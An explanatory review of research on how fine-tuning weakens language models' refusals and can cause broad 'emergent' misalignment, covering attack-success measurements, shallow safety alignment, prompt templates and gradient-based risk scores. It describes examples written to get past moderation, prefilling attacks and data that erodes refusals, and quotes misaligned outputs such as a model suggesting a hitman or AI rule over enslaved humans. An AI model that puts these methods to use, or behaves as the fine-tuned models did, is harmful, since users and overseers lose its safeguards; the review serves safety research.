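# Which fine-tuning data weakens refusals and which causes broad misalignment

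## Refusals, fine-tuning and the two effects to be explained

Fine-tuning further trains a language model on a comparatively small set of new examples. People do it to fit a general model to one job, such as tutoring a school's pupils or writing code for a particular company. Some fine-tune models whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, while others upload their examples to a developer such as OpenAI, which runs the training and gives them access to the changed model. Either way, fine-tuning can change how the model behaves on subjects the new examples don't cover, and two of these side effects bear on safety. Training on harmless examples can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and training on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to questions about marriage or money.

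The two effects are superficially similar, since in both a well-behaved model behaves worse after fine-tuning. Whether they share a cause is a separate question, and the answer affects what someone preparing training data should look for.

### Safety-trained chat models

A large language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, its developer runs an enormous body of writing through the model and adjusts the weights so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that predicting the next token is a different aim from following instructions while staying helpful, truthful and harmless. Developers close this gap with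 techniques that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-training. They train the model on sample conversations, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The result is a chat model, which replies to users as an assistant.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model what to decline. For years, it typically produced flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), an OpenAI paper, gives the typical example of a user who asks how to make a bomb and a model that answers "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." OpenAI changed its training method with GPT-5. A grader now scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A dangerous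 answer therefore gets no reward however useful it is, while a general answer that omits the dangerous detail, or a refusal that suggests an alternative, can still get a substantial one. A model trained this way can reply safely without apologizing, so counting apologies is a poor way to measure its safety. Llama-2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which recur in the fine-tuning experiments, all predate the change.

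Safety training does not delete what a model learned in pre-training. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model keeps its internal representations of harmful content, and alignment mostly teaches it to route them to a refusal instead of an answer. If so, this would help explain why modest further training can disturb refusals.

### What supervised fine-tuning changes

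The experiments mostly use supervised fine-tuning, in which every example is a prompt paired with the answer that the model should learn to give. Qi and colleagues write an example as a system prompt $s$ (standing instructions, sometimes empty), a user message $u$ and a target answer $a$. Training looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ to the existing weights $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

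Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the target answer after reading the prompt. Since the model produces an answer one token at a time, the loss is the sum of one penalty per token. The penalty is about 0.7 for a token that the model gives a probability of one half, and about 4.6 for a token that it gives a probability of one in a hundred. Training therefore pushes hardest on the parts of the target answer that the model gives a low probability.

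*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) computes the loss only on the tokens that the model has to generate, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) likewise masks everything except the assistant's answer, so the prompt adds no loss of its own. But the model still reads the prompt, which changes how probable the answer is. The same answer can therefore teach different things when it follows different requests, and much of the evidence on broad misalignment depends on this.

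Many studies do not adjust all the weights. They use a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Where the model has a large matrix of weights $W$, the adapted model uses

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and the rank $r$ is the narrow dimension that they share. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights; a rank-32 adapter for it holds about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the correction counts. Schreiber and Goldstein use rank 32 and $\alpha = 64$, matching the earlier insecure-code work, which makes the multiplier 2. Domingues and colleagues use the same two numbers but divide by the square root of the rank, which makes it about 11. Two studies can report the same rank and $\alpha$ and still apply quite different corrections, and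 that is one reason to distrust comparisons of raw rates between papers.

### Refusal erosion and broad misalignment

Refusal erosion is a fall, after fine-tuning, in how often a model declines harmful requests. For example, a user asks for a text message that impersonates a bank to get the recipient's password. The original model declines, but the fine-tuned one replies, "Here's a short version: 'Your account is locked. Reply with your password to restore access.'" The harmful aim comes from the user's request, and the model has only stopped refusing it.

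Broad misalignment means harmful, deceptive or anti-human answers to ordinary questions unrelated to the training data. For example, a user asks only for something to do on a rainy Sunday, and the model replies, "Visit an elderly neighbour and find out where she keeps her savings. She won't notice for weeks."

Both of those answers are invented, but real ones can be worse. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. When a user then said they had had enough of their husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman. It also said, when asked for philosophical thoughts, that AIs should rule and humans should be enslaved. The team first released the experiment in February 2025 and coined the name "emergent misalignment" for broad misalignment that results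 from narrow training.

Domingues and colleagues treat weakened refusals and emergent misalignment as related but distinct. They count misalignment as emergent only if both the test question and the bad content lie outside the subject of the training data, and if the change is more than a loss of competence. A model trained on bad medical advice that then gives more bad medical advice doesn't meet this definition, but it does if it also starts recommending fraud in answer to non-medical questions.

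Almost any fine-tuning can weaken alignment slightly, so Schreiber and Goldstein count a model as emergently misaligned only if it is significantly less aligned after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code. The secure-code run is a matched control, a second fine-tuning run whose data differs from the first's in one chosen property. How much a study can establish about causes depends largely on how good its matched controls are.

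### How researchers measure the two effects

Refusals are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Qi and colleagues built a widely used test set, later named HEx-PHI, from the lists of forbidden uses in Meta's and OpenAI's policies. It has 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories. They had GPT-4 read each reply together with the policy and score its harm from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that score 5. Guo and colleagues use the same test set but count every reply that a judge model labels unsafe. If a model gives unsafe replies to 3 of the 330 instructions before fine-tuning and to 99 afterwards, its attack success rate has risen from about 1% to 30%.

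A judge that reads the whole reply handles safe-completions properly because it counts a cautious general answer as safe. But a study that counts only replies scored 5 will report a lower figure than one that counts every unsafe reply, even on identical replies.

Broad misalignment needs a different kind of test because there is no harmful request to refuse. Betley and colleagues use eight open questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world and how to make a quick buck. They sample many answers to each at temperature 1, so that the model's replies vary. A judge model, GPT-4o, gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give the usual thresholds in *Conditional misalignment*. They drop answers with a coherence score of 50 or less, and the misalignment rate is the share of the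 remaining answers with an alignment score below 30.

If a model gives 100 answers to each of the eight questions, all 800 are coherent, and 160 score below 30 for alignment, the rate is 20%. If the judge throws out 40 of the other answers as incoherent, the same 160 are about 21% of the remaining 760. The rate also doesn't show how the bad answers are spread across questions. The 160 could be 20 from every question or 80 from each of two questions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted.

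The best-known result in this literature is from Betley and colleagues, who report that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 0% before. The 20% comes from eight questions that, as Schreiber and Goldstein note, the team selected post hoc because they showed interesting behaviour. The 48 questions the team had registered in advance gave 6%. The 20% is best read as the rate on questions that are good at exposing the effect. It is still useful for comparing models on the same eight questions, and an unchanged model would be unlikely to reach it through lucky selection. But it is a poor estimate of how often the fine-tuned model would misbehave with the public, and Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict practical harm.

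### One coding request in three versions

The insecure-code data give the clearest example of how training sets could differ. One example asks for a function that copies a file. The code in the answer copies the file and then runs `os.chmod(destination, 0o777)`, which lets every account on the machine read, alter and run the copy. The answer is only code, with no comment or warning, so we call it the silent version.

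In a safe version, the request is identical and the answer differs only in its last three digits, ending with, say, `0o600`, which lets only the file's owner read and change it.

In another version, the assistant again gives the insecure code without comment, including `0o777`, but the user has explained that he teaches a course on secure coding and needs vulnerable examples for his students. Betley and colleagues built a dataset of such exchanges, with varied wording and varied legitimate reasons, as the educational control.

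The surface distribution of a dataset is its topic, wording, format, length and prompt template. The silent and safe versions are nearly the same in these respects, with the same requests, the same programming language, and answers of similar length and appearance. Implied intent is what an example suggests about why the assistant answers as it does. The silent version suggests an assistant that is careless or means harm, because the assistant puts a vulnerability into the work of someone who trusts it. In the teacher's version, the assistant writes the same code because it was told to.

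Intent here means the purpose a reader could infer from the text, and does not imply that a model has intentions. The definition is limited in this way because Gupta and colleagues list intention among the concepts that misalignment research borrows from human psychology without defining them precisely enough to measure. Experimenters can still vary implied intent by rewriting the request and keeping the answer the same. One reason this could matter is that the training loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the answer given the request. After an ordinary request, a well-trained model should give the unsafe line a low probability, so training on it changes the weights a lot. After a request for unsafe code, the same line is much more probable, so training on it changes them less.

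Each pair of the three versions differs in more than one property. The silent and safe versions have almost the same form, but they differ both in whether the code is dangerous and in what it implies about the assistant. The silent and teacher's versions contain the same dangerous code but differ in the implied intent, and the teacher's version also adds words to every prompt, which changes the form slightly. Comparing the silent and teacher's versions is the better test of intent because their answers, which the model trains on, are identical.

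### The hypothesis and its predictions

The hypothesis under test is that the weakening of refusals depends on the surface distribution of the fine-tuning data, while broad misalignment depends on the intent the data implies.

Betley and colleagues proposed the intent half after finding that neither secure code nor the educational control produced similar misalignment. The surface half has no single source. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists particular content features, and similarity between the fine-tuning data and the original safety-training data, among the known causes of safety loss. But *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes the loss as dependent on the task and not on similarity, and Guo and colleagues look for the cause mainly in the geometry of the aligned model, which would make the choice of harmless data matter less.

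If surface distribution governs refusal erosion, then:

- Harmless datasets of equal size should erode refusals by different amounts when their format, wording or template differs, although none of them implies any ill will.
- Safe and silently unsafe code should erode refusals about equally, because they look nearly the same.
- Rewriting harmless examples into another form, with their content kept, should change the damage.

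If implied intent governs broad misalignment, then:

- Unsafe answers should cause it when they come unasked and should not cause it when the user has a legitimate reason to want them.
- Harmful advice on medicine or finance, which looks nothing like code, should cause it too.
- Harmless data should not cause it, whatever their format.

The surface half is less specific, because it leaves open which forms do the most damage, so almost any difference between two harmless datasets could count as support. Its firmer prediction is that implied intent should make little difference to refusals once the form is fixed. The intent half is easier to test, since a single harmless dataset that reliably produced broad misalignment would count against it. So would a finding that a teacher's request only hid the misalignment from the standard questions. The division may not be clean, since Betley and colleagues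 found that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the test question asked for an answer formatted as code.

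## Experiments that fine-tune on ordinary harmless data

The simplest way to test whether ordinary data weakens refusals is to count how many harmful requests a chat model answers before and after it is fine-tuned on that data. Qi and colleagues did this in 2023, and most later work either repeats their experiment on newer models or tries to explain the result.

### The 2023 experiment

The team used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with seven billion weights. They trained on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Each model went through a dataset once (one epoch). They trained all of Llama-2's weights using Meta's recommended settings. For each dataset, they used the same system prompt before, during and after training, so a change of prompt could not explain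 a change in the answers.

Fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI from 5.5% to 31.8%, and fine-tuning on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. The starting figures differ because each dataset has its own system prompt. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8%. The harmless data did much less damage, but users can do that damage unintentionally.

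The team raised Llama-2's learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, from 0.00002 to 0.00005, and cut the batch size, the number of examples averaged into each update, from 128 to between 16 and 64. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, possibly because the updates were larger and less stable. Extra epochs did not reliably add to the harm. The team guesses that overfitted models get worse at answering everything, including harmful requests. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), by contrast, attack success kept rising with every added epoch, though it rose less on maths and code than on harmful data. The two results may be compatible, because task accuracy also kept rising in those runs, and a model that stays competent can keep becoming more compliant.

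Refusals weakened unevenly across HEx-PHI's 11 categories. Requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning got through more easily than the rest, in both models and after every harmless dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety data may have covered these subjects thinly, or that the pre-training text was itself unbalanced. An average over all categories can therefore hide a large loss in one of them. Adding refusals to the training data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8% with 250 refusals mixed into Alpaca and 22.1% with 1,000, about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

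### Newer models and a hundred examples

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 are obsolete, so their results are a poor guide to what a company would see today. The most dramatic newer results come from Guo and colleagues, who in 2026 fine-tuned two open-weight models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on as few as 100 harmless examples.

The experiment started from three versions of each model. The first was the model as its developer released it. The second, Align-256, was the released model after further training on 256 safety examples. The third, Align-10k, was instead trained further on roughly 10,000 harmful prompts from a public collection, each paired with an explicit refusal written by GPT-4o. Before any harmless fine-tuning, the second and third versions both had an attack success rate of 0% on HEx-PHI. The table gives the rates after training on Alpaca, as percentages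 averaged over two runs.

| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1, Align-256 | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1, Align-10k | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
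| Qwen2.5, Align-256 | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5, Align-10k | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

With batches of 20 and five epochs, 100 examples give only 25 updates. When all the weights were trained, those 25 updates weakened refusals about as much as the 1,250 updates from 5,000 examples. Training on 100 examples from Dolly gave similar rates, between 64.5% and 79.6%. With LoRA, refusals weakened much less when there was little data, and the effect grew with the amount of data.

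Training all the weights also damaged the models in other ways. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%, the released Llama-3.1 fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Few developers would deploy a model that had lost so much knowledge. These runs also used a learning rate two and a half times the one Meta recommended for Llama-2 and a far smaller batch, and Qi and colleagues had already found that such settings make erosion worse. The LoRA figures are therefore closer to ordinary practice. The most worrying number in the table is arguably the 44.8% for the released Llama-3.1 after 5,000 examples with LoRA, rather than the higher 85.7%, because the LoRA model still scored 65.3% on MMLU and would have looked fit for use.

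The extra-trained versions probably don't represent commercial models well. They are released chat models given a short extra round of training on flat refusals, whereas commercial developers train for far longer, usually with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI now also rewards careful partial answers. Guo and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Attack success still rose from 0% to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples. They did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they say it is unknown whether the fragility persists in much larger frontier models. The released Llama and Qwen models are more representative because their developers used full-scale safety training, but both are small and two years old.

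### Smaller losses, and "harmless" sets with flagged items

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that refusals weakened far less. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. A judge model scored the replies to three sets of harmful requests on a scale from 1, a clear refusal, to 5. Every model averaged between 1.00 and 1.69 on every set, which they describe as close to the models' original behaviour. In 2023, fine-tuning on Alpaca had raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average from 1.29 to 2.47 on a similar scale.

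Differences in training method and tests may explain why the two teams' results seem to conflict, even though both trained the same Llama-3.1 model on Alpaca data. In one run, Wang and colleagues used LoRA with 100 examples and 250 updates, and the score on AdvBench, a set of 520 blunt harmful requests, went from 1.01 to 1.00. Guo and colleagues also found no loss of safety after 100 examples when they used LoRA. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured one fine-tuned Llama-2 at 0.26% on AdvBench and at 11.00% on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 requests that they wrote in the four categories where refusals seemed weakest. A model can therefore average near 1 on AdvBench and still refuse less often on other harmful requests.

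The low scores are good evidence that light fine-tuning on a little ordinary data can have only mild effects on safety, but weaker evidence that newer models resist those effects. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and the same Llama-3.1 model, though less than training on harmful data did.

Wang and colleagues also checked the data with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or harmful. It flagged 0.6% of the cleaned Alpaca examples and 5.0% of a set derived from the ten "absolutely obedient agent" examples that Qi and colleagues had written in 2023 to get past moderation. OpenAI's moderation tool and the GPT-4 judge had flagged none of those ten, so whether a dataset counts as harmless depends partly on the filter. Some of the flagged items may be false alarms. But ten harmful examples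 can undo most of a model's refusals, so a few in a supposedly clean set could confound the results. Maths problems are a cleaner test for this reason.

### Refusals that depend on the opening words

One explanation for the fragility is that safety training mainly changes the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The Llama-2 base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When they forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate dropped to 2.1%. In ordinary writing, instructions seldom follow a refusal, so a model that has only learned to continue text usually continues a refusal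 once it has begun.

Safety training can exploit this. Write $x$ for a harmful request, $h$ for a harmful answer and $h_1$ for its first token. Then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives. If training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, the harmful answer becomes 500 times less likely. The model would still finish the answer as readily as before if something got it past the first word.

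To check whether this had happened, the team compared the next-token probabilities of the aligned and base models at each position in a harmful answer. The probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The team also gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the opening of a harmful answer and let it continue. The continuations were harmful 42.1% of the time when the opening was five tokens long and 57.0% of the time when it was forty.

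Harmless data can disturb those opening tokens because chat models learn to start ordinary answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in a typical task dataset go straight to the point. The model assigns low probability to the dataset's first tokens, so the largest updates concern the opening of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that these updates over-generalize and weaken the refusal openings too. This explanation fits their finding that most of the rise in attack success came in the first ten updates. When they trained Llama-2 on SAMSum, a dataset of chat summaries, attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in ten updates and reached only 25.5% after more than 600. On a dataset of database queries, it reached 13.6% after ten updates and 14.9% at the end.

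They also tested the idea by intervening in the training. Their modified loss multiplies the usual update for the token at position $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1, and $\Delta_t$ is the log-probability that the original model gives the target token minus the log-probability that the current model gives it. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was. The constant $\beta_t$ sets how quickly. The team used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become about 2.7 times as probable as it originally was, its updates count for 24% of their normal size under $\beta = 2$, but for 95% under $\beta = 0.1$.

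With this constraint on the first five tokens, attack success after fine-tuning on SAMSum was 3.2%, against 23.4% with ordinary training, and the summaries were nearly as good. A weak constraint on every token did not protect refusals, and a strong one on every token protected them but ruined task performance. This experiment is the best evidence for the shallow account, because limiting the supposed cause removed most of the effect.

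In the same experiment, Gemma-1.1-7B, an open-weight model from Google, also refused with a stock opening in 96.7% of cases, yet harmless fine-tuning raised its rate of harmful answers only from 1.8% to at most 2.9%. Shallow alignment alone may not be enough for fine-tuning to erode safety, but Gemma's learning rate was also only a quarter of Llama-2's, so the comparison does not settle the question. Training can make alignment less shallow. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2 to return to a refusal after the first words of a harmful answer, it lost less safety in later harmless fine-tuning. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100 of the answer.

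### Recognition without refusal, and drift

Guo and colleagues offer a second explanation, the routing account, in which fine-tuning damages the step between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. They compare the scores of typical refusal words and typical compliance words at successive layers, just before the model produces the first word of its answer. In the aligned model, refusal words score higher in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rises through those layers, but the compliance score rises earlier and ends higher.

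Some of their other evidence is weaker than it looks. Copying the final layer's internal state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of refusal words' original lead. But the model computes its next word directly from that state, so copying it would transfer most of the behaviour wherever the damage was. Starting the reply with a refusal phrase cut the attack success rate on the damaged Align-10k Llama from 59.6% to 2.1%, and they infer that its knowledge of harm had survived. A refusal phrase had much the same effect on the Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, so the result could reflect an ordinary tendency to continue text rather than surviving safety knowledge.

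A small amount of safety training can restore refusals, which suggests that harmless fine-tuning suppresses them without erasing the model's ability to recognize harm. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after a 100-example run, and 50 were enough after a 5,000-example run. Similarly, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless training of models that take sound as input suppressed refusal but left the detection of harm intact. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) qualifies the shallow account by suggesting that refusal may be shallow even though the recognition of harm is not. It found that when the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn are inserted into a harmful answer, the model's internal state at those tokens signals harm more clearly the further into the answer they are placed.

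A third account needs nothing special about the data. The loss in harmless fine-tuning has no term for refusals, so training can move the weights in directions that affect refusals without meeting any resistance. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights, Guo and colleagues approximate the resulting departure from the original refusals as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta,$$

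where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive refusals are to movement in each direction. If a few directions have very high sensitivity, a modest random drift along them is enough. After 100 examples, the highest sensitivity in one part of the final layer had grown 11.2-fold for refusals, against 1.2-fold for a science quiz that served as a comparison.

By the same measure, safety training had made refusals about a hundred times less sensitive in most layers, which should make them harder for small changes to dislodge. The sensitivity rose only after the harmless training that did the damage, so it could be a symptom of the damage rather than its cause, which leaves a gap in this part of the argument. The behavioural evidence for drift is simpler and stronger. Random examples from Alpaca broke refusals, and so did examples chosen for having the least conflict with safety training, though usually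 to a lesser degree. LoRA, which limits how the weights can move, delayed the loss of refusals but did not prevent it.

These accounts can all be partly true, since drift may weaken refusals mainly by changing the opening words of an answer, where the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it is easiest to disrupt. But they lead to different predictions about the training data. If refusals weaken mainly because the opening words change, a dataset's format should matter a great deal, and changing how its answers begin should change how much refusals weaken. If any drift can weaken refusals, the choice of harmless data should matter less than the learning rate and the number of updates.

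### Prompt templates

Before these mechanisms were worked out in detail, Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of one surface property, the prompt template. This is the fixed text around a user's message, including any system prompt and the markers that show where the message starts and ends. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the same GSM8K maths problems with different templates, then tested each resulting model with every template.

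When the researchers used a plain chat template in both training and testing, fine-tuning raised attack success on DirectHarm4 from 2.75% to 11.00%. When they added Meta's recommended safety prompt to the template at both stages, fine-tuning raised it from 0% to 18.08%, a worse result than without the safety prompt. When they trained with the plain template and added the safety prompt only for testing, a strategy they named "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", attack success was 1.08%. Maths accuracy was 30.0% with this strategy, against 33.5% with the safety prompt at both stages.

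The comparison between 18.08% and 1.08% is well controlled because the test prompt, the maths problems and the original model are identical, and only the training template differs. Results were similar with two other chat templates. Among the models trained on one of the three templates, the one trained on the test template did worst. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. Its rate rose from 0.75% to 27.00% with the safety prompt in both training and testing, and was 4.50% with the safety prompt only at test time.

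Refusals weakened most on prompts that resembled the training data. One test used 100 prompts that began like a GSM8K problem and ended with a harmful request. The original Llama-2, with the plain template, answered 4% of these, and the version fine-tuned on maths answered 22%. Mixing about 2,500 refusals of ordinary harmful requests into the training data cut the rate on DirectHarm4 to 0.25%, but the model still answered 14% of the maths-like prompts, so refusals learned in one form only partly carried over to another.

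A safety prompt also has a meaning, however, and training a model to do maths under one may teach it that the prompt can be ignored. Lyu and colleagues found that a model trained with one safety prompt also became less safe when they tested it with a differently worded one, as one would expect if it had learned something about safety prompts in general. The result does not rest on the safety prompt alone, because the other chat templates carry no such message. But the safety prompt produced the largest effect, and that effect is the hardest to attribute purely to form.

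### What harmless data can establish about causes

These experiments show that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the person doing it has no ill intent and the examples are harmless. The maths problems are the clearest case, since they contain nothing a filter could plausibly flag, yet models trained on them answered harmful requests more often.

Implied intent may still play a part when the training data shows no ill intent. Nearly every Alpaca example shows an assistant doing what the user asks, which could teach a model that its role is to obey. The ten "absolutely obedient agent" examples teach the same lesson in a more extreme form. They contain no harmful requests, yet they raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3% after ten epochs, far more than Alpaca did. But they also train the model to open with a fixed affirmative phrase, and the test used the same system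 prompt and form of request as the training. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effects of obedience, the opening phrase and the matching template.

Comparisons between ordinary datasets have the same weakness. Lyu and colleagues used the plain template in both training and testing and found that Llama-2's rate on DirectHarm4 rose from 2.75% to 36.25% after fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a collection of general instructions, but fell from 4.50% to 3.05% after fine-tuning on ChatDoctor, a set of medical questions and answers. The data clearly matter, but the two datasets differ in subject, length, wording and range of tasks, and any of these could be responsible. A before-and-after test of one dataset gives even weaker evidence about the cause, because the result also depends on the model, the learning rate and whether all the weights are trained.

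## Studies that rank harmless examples by the damage they do

Whole datasets differ in too many ways at once to compare cleanly, so several studies since 2024 have compared examples within a single dataset. Researchers score each example for risk before training, fine-tune copies of one model on high-scoring and low-scoring examples, and compare how many harmful requests each copy answers. Companies could use these scores to find risky examples in their own data and remove them or check them by hand. The scores could also help explain the damage, since the risky examples may have something in common.

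### How a risk score works

Most scores measure how close a harmless example is to known harmful examples, in which the assistant complies with a harmful request. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, measured closeness in two ways. The first uses the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads. They represented each example by the list of activations in the last layer at the final token of the answer.

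The second uses gradients. The gradient of an example lists, for every weight in the model, how the loss on that example would change if the weight changed slightly, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Two examples with similar gradients push the weights the same way, even if one is about cooking and the other about theft. If a model takes one small training step on a harmless example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, its loss on a harmful example $z'$ falls by approximately

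$$\eta\,\langle g(z),\, g(z')\rangle,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and the brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. When the dot product is positive, the step on the harmless example also makes the harmful answer more probable.

Raw dot products favour examples with long gradients, which in practice often means short answers. He and colleagues corrected for this by dividing out the lengths, which gives the cosine similarity

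$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\langle a,b\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

It is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

Suppose a model had only two weights and a harmful answer had the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5. Harmless example A has the gradient (8, 6), with length 10, and harmless example B has the gradient (0, 2), with length 2. Their dot products with the harmful gradient are 48 and 8, so A looks six times as risky as B, mostly because its gradient is five times as long. The cosines are 48/50 = 0.96 for A and 8/10 = 0.80 for B.

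A still looks riskier until we also compare both examples with a refusal of the same harmful request, whose gradient is (4, 3). A's cosine with the refusal is 50/50 = 1, and B's is 6/10 = 0.60. Subtracting these from the cosines with the harmful answer gives −0.04 for A and 0.20 for B. Training on A would make the refusal more probable too, while training on B favours the harmful answer. A harmful answer and a refusal of the same request share the request and the chat format, among other things, so similarity to harmful answers alone partly measures features unrelated to harm.

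He et al. found that comparing examples with refusals as well as harmful answers greatly improved their ranking. When they ranked Dolly examples only by gradient similarity to harmful answers, fine-tuning on the 100 highest-ranked gave an attack success rate of 4.9% and the 100 lowest-ranked gave 47.9%, although the highest-ranked were meant to be the most damaging. When they subtracted the similarity to refusals, the highest-ranked gave 53.3% and the lowest-ranked 17.5%.

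In real models, which have billions of weights, nearly all of these gradients are close to right angles to the harmful gradients. List-style examples had an average cosine of 0.05 with the harmful gradients (about 87 degrees), GSM8K maths problems had 0.01 (about 89 degrees), and random selections had about −0.04 (about 92 degrees). The differences are tiny, but their effects can add up over many updates.

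### Lists and maths

He et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 Alpaca examples at a time, after removing entries with openly harmful keywords. They then tested the model on AdvBench and counted an attack as successful only if a judge model gave the reply the top harm score of 5. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 13.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples and 71.0% after fine-tuning on the 100 examples whose activations were closest to those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave a slightly lower rate, 65.8%. The paper's conclusion describes the increase as a rise in "GPT-3.5 ASR" from under 20% to over 70%, where GPT-3.5 is the judge, not the fine-tuned model.

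The Alpaca examples ranked highest by activations were all questions with list or bullet-point answers, such as five ways to motivate yourself. Ranking by gradients gave a more varied set. With one group of harmful references, 45 of the top 100 asked for a list, and with another, 32 were maths or unit conversions. To test whether these formats were risky in themselves, the researchers picked 100 list examples and 100 maths examples at random from Alpaca. Attack success was 39.4% after fine-tuning on the lists and 56.3% after fine-tuning on the maths.

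Lists and sums also differ from the rest of Alpaca in content, so the team ran a more telling experiment that changed only the form. They took random question-and-answer pairs and rewrote the answers as lists, for example by putting "1." at the start. Attack success was 55.5% after fine-tuning on the rewritten pairs and 13.0% after fine-tuning on the originals. The questions were the same, the answers had nearly the same content, and neither version suggests an assistant with bad motives. The comparison is strong evidence that surface form can greatly affect how much refusals weaken.

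But the experiment doesn't show that lists are dangerous in general. A "1." at the start changes the first token of the answer, where refusals are easiest to disturb, and He and colleagues suggest that this may shift the reply from an apology to a first step. AdvBench may also exaggerate the effect, because many of its requests ask for tutorials or step-by-step instructions, which a list answers naturally. Lyu and colleagues had found that refusals weakened most on prompts that resembled the training prompts, and here they could be weakening most on requests whose natural answers resemble the training answers. A test of requests for threatening letters might show a smaller effect.

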